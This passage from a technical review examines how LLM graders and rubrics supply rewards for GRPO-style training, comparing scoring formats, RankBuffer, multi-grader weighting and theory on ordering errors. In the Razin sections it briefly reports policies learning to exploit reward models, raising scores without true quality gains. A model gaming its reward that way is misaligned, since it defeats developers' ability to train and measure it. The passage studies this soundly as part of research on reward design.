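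Narrow criteria often overlap, so a response that meets one tends to meet similar ones. Adding up their scores with equal weights would count the same merit several times. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate how the criteria correlate across responses and give less weight to those that are correlated, which requires no expert labels.

They tested the rubrics on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, in which GPT-4o wrote both responses, and on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

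| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, correlated criteria weighted less | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written without seeing any responses was worse than no rubric. On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from showing the model sample responses. On the human preferences, only the split rubrics beat having no rubric. For training, the samples should probably come from the policy being trained, since a criterion that separates GPT-4o's responses from Gemini's may not separate eight attempts by one model. The developer would also have to repeat the process as the policy improves and starts to meet the new criteria.

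### Comparing responses directly

Pairwise grading does not use a scale. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade the same 7,000 pairs twice, once by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two responses, with ties allowed.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Pair agreement, ties dropped | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair agreement, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
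| Recovery, choosing the better of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Agreement also rose among the pairs that each method separated, so breaking ties explains only part of the improvement. Among the pairs that separate scoring had tied, comparisons were 66.3% accurate for the smallest differences in quality, which matter most for GRPO, and 94.1% accurate for the largest. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the figures in both columns.

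Comparisons lost their advantage over scores when graders had to choose the best of four responses, either by scoring the four or by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons.

This may be partly because comparisons have to be combined. With four responses, each has between zero and three wins, so two or three can tie for first place, and one wrong comparison can move the best response out of first place. But the test was small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also almost four times the 21.0% in the main audit, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the grading format. Neither result establishes which format is better for a group of eight. A developer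 would need to compare the two on whole groups, because success on isolated pairs does not guarantee a good ranking.

### Reusing earlier comparisons

Ranking a whole group of responses by comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, and the comparisons are usually thrown away after one training step. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of them. For each training prompt, it stores a short list of earlier responses, called anchors, in order of quality. The list starts with four responses from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers.

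When the policy produces a new group of eight responses, the grader compares each one separately with the four anchors and places it in one of five positions: above, below or between them. If two or more responses land in the same position, the grader orders those in one further call. Combining the positions with these orderings gives a full ranking, and the method assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst response to +1 for the best.

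The anchor list changes as the policy changes. A response better than every anchor becomes the new top anchor, and one worse than every anchor can become the new bottom. If three or more responses land between the same two anchors, the method adds one from the middle to split the interval. It removes inner anchors that have had no new responses next to them for three passes through the data. Over four passes, the average list grew from 4 to about 7.5 anchors, mostly through additions at the top and in the upper part of the range.

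To test it, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with different kinds of reward and averaged the results over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation.

| Reward | Average benchmark score | Grader calls | Grader tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0–10 score per response, GRPO | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| One 0–10 score per response, DAPO | 53.4 | 31,000 | 24 million |
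| Three knockout tournaments per group | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 million |
| Every pair, rewarded by wins | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |

RankBuffer came within half a point of the best method that compared every pair, while using less than half the tokens. It made only slightly more calls than separate scoring, but each call was about three times as long because it included the anchors. Removing the second call, which orders responses given the same place, lowered the average to 54.3. Giving the grader only the anchors' labels, without their text, lowered the score on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, from 82.8 to 51.9.

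The same Qwen model supplied the training rewards and judged all four benchmarks. If it is biased toward some style, a method that trains the policy to match that bias more efficiently will score higher, whether or not people would agree that the responses are better. *RankBuffer* did not compare any of the rankings with experts' rankings, so it shows only that finer rewards from a grader produce a policy the same grader prefers.

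The method also doesn't allow ties. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, it gives the first of eight ranked responses an advantage of +1.43 and the last −1.43, whether the responses are equally good or range from excellent to dangerous. A developer who found in testing that experts often tie the policy's responses should be wary of any reward that forces a full ranking.

### More than one grader

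Repeated grading won't fix the order of two responses if the grader is confidently wrong about it, but a different model may not make the same mistake. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five graders, using the same medical rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

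Simply averaging two graders did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.296 and 0.338 on their own and 0.307 together. Liu and colleagues then developed RaRE, which combines graders in two steps. The first uses the probabilities behind each rating on a scale from 1 to 5. It calculates the expected rating and its variance for each grader, and weights the grader by

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

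Suppose one grader puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, their variances are 0 and 4, and their weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

The second step removes responses on which the graders disagree strongly. If their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the remaining responses in its group, so the response has zero advantage and no effect on the policy. The threshold for the medical prompts was 0.30, or a gap of 1.2 points.

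The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as graders scored 0.364 on HealthBench. Using confidence weighting without the removal step lowered the score to 0.330, which was below the score with either grader alone. Using removal with plain integer ratings lowered it to 0.295. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

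The HealthBench gain is somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o-mini was both a training grader and the benchmark's grader, although RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the responses. The threshold is a bigger concern. In a trial with Gemini and DeepSeek, a threshold of 0.30 removed 5% of responses and gave a score of 0.330, while 0.35 removed 2% and gave 0.273. A data change this small seems unlikely to cause a drop that large, so much of the drop may be chance variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using 1,000 of the prompts in the final HealthBench comparison.

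For group-relative training, disagreement is better measured after subtracting each grader's group mean from its ratings. Otherwise, if one grader rates everything 1.5 points lower than the other, every response exceeds the threshold, even though both graders order the group identically. Removing responses on which the graders disagree can also discard the most valuable verdicts. When one grader notices a tenfold overdose and the other misses it, their ratings differ sharply, so the response is removed and the policy learns nothing from it. A developer working on medical prompts might do better to send such cases to an expert or a stronger grader.

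### What each remedy costs

The number of grader calls for a group of eight responses varies widely.

| Method | Calls per group of eight |
|---|---|
| One score per response, printed or expected | 8 |
| RankBuffer | About 9 |
| Two graders, one score each | 16 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 |
| Every pair, in one order | 28 |
| Five gradings of each response | 40 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 |
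| K criteria, each graded separately | 8 × K |

Grading criteria separately soon takes more calls than any other option. A rubric with 5 criteria needs 40 calls per group, and one with 20 needs 160. Shen and colleagues' rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20 as the model split them, which would raise the calls per group from 56 to 160. Calls also differ in length. A verdict on one criterion can be a single token, whereas a pairwise call has to include two full responses. In the *RankBuffer* experiments, grading three to five criteria separately took more calls than comparing every pair, but fewer than half as many tokens.

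Expected scores require no extra calls, so they are the natural remedy to try first when the grader's probabilities are available. Clipping also requires no extra calls if the developer already grades criteria one at a time. The developer should then test the best-looking remedy on expert-ranked prompts that weren't used to choose it, because when six methods are compared on 100 prompts, some of the best one's lead will be due to luck.

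## Whether better ordering produces a better trained model

All of these remedies assume that a grader whose ranking is closer to the experts' will train a better model. This is true at the extremes, since training on a rubric's reversed scores leaves the model much worse than it was before. The evidence is weaker for graders that are already decent. Ranking accuracy predicts training results only loosely, and the experiments with the largest gains changed several things about the grader at once.

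### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to care about order, especially near the top. They consider a policy trained until it reaches the best possible balance between scoring highly and staying close to its starting point. A known result gives the probability of each response at that balance:

new probability ∝ old probability · e^(score / β)

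The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A smaller β lets training change the policy more.

The theorem measures a response's true quality by its percentile among the starting policy's responses, so 0.9 means better than 90% of them. It assumes that the grader's scores also spread evenly from 0 to 1, though they may go to the wrong responses. If q(u) is the true quality of the response that the grader scores at u, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

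win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

This is an average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the grader's score. When β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of responses gets 63% of the weight and the lowest-scoring half gets less than 1%. How far the policy drifts depends only on β, whatever mistakes the grader makes.

The formula can distinguish between graders that have the same pair agreement. In the table, one grader reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, and another reverses the order of the better half.

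| Grader | Pairs in the right order | Win rate at β = 1 | Win rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 58% | 90% |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 57% | 90% |
| Better half reversed | 75% | 56% | 60% |

With light training (β = 1), the errors have little effect, wherever they fall. With heavier training, the two flawed graders produce win rates 30 points apart, although each orders exactly three quarters of the pairs correctly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a grader that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly can come close to the best possible result, provided the policy moves far enough from its starting point.

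The theorem relies on three strong assumptions. The first is that the grader's score depends only on true quality, which rules out random noise and a preference for long answers. The second is that responses of different quality never tie exactly, although ties near full marks are one of the most common faults of rubric graders. The third is that training reaches its optimum, whereas GRPO takes a limited number of steps using small groups. The theorem shows where grading errors do the most harm, but it can't predict how much harm a real grader's errors will do.

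### Rubrics refined on strong responses

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then compare two responses and add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. To refine a rubric repeatedly, they scored a pool of responses with the current version and had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring ones.

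They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 health prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family, and its HealthBench score. It also shows how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs of strong responses (from Qwen3-8B) and weaker ones (from the untrained policy), with ties counted as errors.

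| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
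| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The second and third rows come closest to testing the theorem. The Flash-Lite rubrics were more accurate on weaker pairs, and the Pro rubrics were more accurate on strong ones. The Pro rubrics trained the better policy, and did so on finance and general prompts too. But the differences in accuracy are uncertain, because each figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a margin of error of about three points. The rubrics that were most accurate on strong pairs did not train the best policy, though the 1.3-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

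Refining a rubric changes much more than how it orders responses. It adds criteria, which break ties. Ties count as errors, so breaking them may by itself account for some of the improvement in accuracy. Refinement also adds medical knowledge to the rubric. A policy rewarded for recommending urgent imaging will learn to recommend it, which may raise its HealthBench score even if the rubric orders the policy's other responses no better than before.

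GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the reward and the test would reflect the same preferences. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from a doctor's. The policy's score also rose on HealthBench, which is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria.

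The ordering of responses seemed to matter more as training went on. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse, while policies trained on the repeatedly refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. This fits the theorem, in which errors among the top responses do more damage the further the policy moves.

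### The right order with too little spread

A grader can order every pair correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the scores within a prompt)^(−1/3)

Dividing every score by 1,000 preserves the order but divides the variance by a million, which makes this minimum time 100 times as long. When scores are close together, updates are small, as the limit in *RAGEN-2* implies. Razin and colleagues show that the updates also can't grow quickly, so the policy barely changes.

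A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. For any starting point, there is a reward that orders every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy. There is also a reward that gets almost every pair wrong but improves the policy quickly, because it places one good response far above all the others.

For their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of a strong reward model called ArmoRM as true quality. They also trained five other reward models, which correctly ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses. They made a sixth reward by shrinking ArmoRM's scores 1,000-fold on half of the prompts, which kept the order perfect but left little spread between scores.

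The perfectly ordered reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores within a prompt and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, for a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. Even ArmoRM's original scores improved the policy more slowly at first than some of the less accurate rewards did. With longer training, though, gains from the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed as the policy exploited their errors.

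These correlations come from very few reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so the case for variance over accuracy depends heavily on the artificial sixth reward. Accuracy also depended on the test data. One reward model ordered 76% of pairs correctly on responses from a public dataset but only 59% on the policy's own responses, where it was the least accurate of the five.

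The result only partly carries over to GRPO. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt but does not divide their advantages by the group's standard deviation. The updates were therefore tiny on the half of the prompts whose scores had been shrunk, and the policy learned almost entirely from the other half. GRPO's division would have restored the advantages to their normal size on every prompt. In preliminary trials, multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the pattern, but this would leave the updates on the shrunken half just as small relative to the rest.

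The warning applies directly to Dr. GRPO and other methods that skip the division. In ordinary GRPO, the main danger of small gaps is that the division amplifies noise.

A wide spread of scores doesn't make up for a bad order, either. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, gave the widest spread for every language model, and the language models learned to score very highly on it. Because it ordered responses poorly, their true quality did not rise as much as their scores. The best reward model also varied from one language model to another, so a grader that worked well for one may not suit another.

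### Errors that do no harm

Pair agreement treats every reversed pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues show that some reversals make no difference to training and that others even help. In their simplified setting, where each response has its own parameters, training raises a response's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) at a rate of

probability of the response · (its score − the policy's average score)

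Training lowers the probability of any response that scores below the average. If a grader gives such a response 0.1 when it should get 0.2, or swaps it with another response well below the average, training generally produces much the same model.

The same formula shows how an error can help. In one of their simulations, the best response scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all the others score −1. Suppose the policy starts by producing the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average score is −0.80. The best response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and the mediocre one's at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre response, which brings its average score close to 0.8, and further training then does little to move it toward anything better.

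If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response is above average, and training moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough. The benefit depends on the mediocre and best responses having little in common, because learning a mediocre response that resembles the best one can also make the best one more likely.

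Shang and colleagues' earlier result, that errors on very improbable responses hardly matter, applies to a fixed training time. The longer that time is, the rarer a response must be for errors on it to stay negligible. *Chasing the Tail* describes the end point of training, by which time rare responses with very high scores have had time to dominate the policy's output. This difference in training time resolves the apparent contradiction between the two theorems, which arises because a policy's best responses are often rare.

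Rubric scores give partial credit, so they can also cause a policy to stop improving while its responses are still mediocre. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only when it met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a policy trained with partial credit could end up meeting only the easy one, while a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned to meet both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

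An expert would presumably rank a response that meets one constraint above a response that meets neither. The all-or-nothing reward gives both the same score, so its ranking is further from the expert's than a partial-credit ranking, yet it sometimes trained the better policy. In other trials, the policy learned both constraints with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so these results don't support coarse scores in general.

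Shang and colleagues used their theory to design a more lenient accuracy measure. It doesn't count an error when a grader ranks a worse response above a better one if all the worse responses for that prompt score below the policy's average. In their training runs with 13 reward models, which again used RLOO and treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth, the new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

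Each correlation is calculated from only 13 reward models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Shang and colleagues suggest that the results are weak because rankings contain only coarse information about quality and because test sets often cover too little of the range of prompts and responses that occur in the policy's training.

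### Finer verdicts and fewer ties

Developers can also change how a grader gives its verdicts and see whether the trained model improves. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Chasing the Tail*) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They used two policies, two graders and two subjects, for eight settings in all, and tested each trained policy on two benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons.

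Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings and led to a higher benchmark score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led to a higher score in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings. The ratings seem to have trained better models because they separated more responses.

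The evidence that better ordering produces a better trained model is weaker than it looks. If the formats were equally good, a given format would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time by chance, and the 16 are not independent because each trained policy counts twice. Most of the differences were also small. With GPT-OSS-20B and the Qwen3-1.7B policy, for example, using ratings raised the HealthBench score from 0.261 to 0.269 and the score on a medical test set from 0.321 to 0.326.

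The accuracy figures for the two formats also measure different things. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses 0.1 in accuracy for each point it differs from the reference. A grader that rates a fully met criterion 9 instead of 10 therefore loses accuracy, while one that answers "true" does not. The reference verdicts came from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from experts, and GPT-OSS-120B also scored the trained models.

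In the same experiments, a grader's tie rate alone was a poor guide to the trained model's performance. When GPT-OSS-20B gave its verdicts without an explanation, ties in one medical setting rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups with all scores equal rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Yet the trained model's scores rose only from 0.261 to 0.262 on HealthBench and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the medical test set. The extra ties may have removed about as much noise as signal. The tie figures come from a single run, so they may not be typical.

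Asking the grader for its verdict before its explanation gave the best trained scores in 12 of 16 settings. With the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, asking for the verdict first produced more ties on medical prompts but also better models after training. In other cases, more ties accompanied worse results. When Qwen2.5-3B judged all of a rubric's criteria in one call, ties for the Qwen3-1.7B policy on science prompts rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the policy's score on the science test set fell from 0.516 to 0.494. But judging the criteria together also made the grader more lenient, so the ties may not have caused the lower score.

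### When label agreement predicts the result

Label agreement is weak evidence of how well a grader orders responses, but it does help identify very poor graders. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five graders with expert labels on 940 criteria, then used each grader to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts. Before training, the model scored 23.4 on a 500-question subset of HealthBench and 48.0 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

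| Grader | Cohen's kappa with experts | F1 | HealthBench subset after training | LLMEval-Med after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The grader that agreed least with the experts trained the weakest policy, and the one that agreed most trained the best policy or one tied for best. The gains level off at a kappa of about 0.76. Going from Qwen3-32B to the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B raised kappa by 0.04 but the HealthBench result by only 0.2 points.

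Kappa was much less useful for choosing among the better graders. Two graders had a kappa of 0.74, but the policies trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6 on HealthBench, and the grader with the higher F1 produced the lower-scoring policy. The correlation between kappa and HealthBench score was 0.84 across all five graders, but only 0.48 without the weakest one.

The gap may have arisen because more of one grader's mistakes were the same for every response to a prompt, and so cancelled out in training. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how the graders ranked responses to the same prompt, so their results can't confirm this. Variation between training runs may also explain part of the gap.

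RuscaRL differs from plain GRPO early in training. It shows parts of the rubric to the policy as the policy writes, and gives some responses in a group more of these hints than others. This probably makes the responses easier to rank. The hints fade out almost completely by a quarter of the way through training, so most of the training used ordinary groups.

### Keeping the verdicts and changing the order

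Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears more directly on order. They kept each rubric's criteria but changed the points, then trained the same policy with ordinary GRPO, without the hints. The grader still answers the same questions about each response, so its label agreement for any given set of responses stays the same. The new points change only the totals, and therefore the order and spacing of the responses.

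| Rubric used in training | HealthBench subset |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 |
| Original points | 52.0 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 |
| Sign of every criterion's points reversed | 4.3 |

Flipping the signs reverses the order, and the policy ended up far worse than it began. A developer who checked only label agreement would have approved all three rubrics. This is the clearest evidence that order within a group affects what the policy learns, though one could predict without a ranking test that a completely reversed rubric would do harm.

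Milder damage to the rubrics reduced the gain much less. When Zhou and colleagues deleted half of each rubric's criteria at random, the trained policy still scored 43.2, keeping about 69% of the original gain. The shorter rubrics must have ordered many responses differently and tied more of them. Training can evidently improve a model despite a good deal of random error, at least when the remaining criteria still reward better responses.

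### What each comparison changed

Most of these experiments changed several properties of the grader together, which makes it hard to attribute the result to order.

| Comparison | What changed | Source of the reference judgments |
|---|---|---|
| *Chasing the Tail*, refined rubrics | Order, ties, number of criteria and medical content | GPT-4.1 |
| Razin and colleagues, shrunken scores | Spacing only, with the order kept perfect | ArmoRM |
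| Shang and colleagues, 13 reward models | Order, spacing and biases | ArmoRM |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, ratings | Order, ties, spacing and verdict accuracy | Three language models |
| Zhou and colleagues, five graders | Everything about the grader | Expert labels on single criteria |
| Zhou and colleagues, reversed points | Order and the direction of the gaps, with the criteria unchanged | Original rubric |

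None of these five papers tested its graders against expert rankings of responses to the same prompt. Only Zhou and colleagues compared graders with experts, and they did so one criterion at a time. The gains from clipping extreme scores and from RankBuffer also come without a test against expert rankings.

The evidence is good enough to reject a grader whose order is badly wrong, especially if it consistently misorders the best responses. It doesn't show how much a trained model would gain from raising pair agreement from 65% to 72%. To measure that, researchers could start with expert rankings of the policy's responses and reverse a chosen share of the pairs. They could then give the resulting ranks evenly spaced rewards, which would keep ties and spacing constant so that only the order varied between training runs. The experts would have to rank new responses as the policy changed, which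 would make the experiment expensive. Researchers would also need to repeat the runs at each level of agreement, because differences between runs can be as large as the effect of a modest improvement in ranking.
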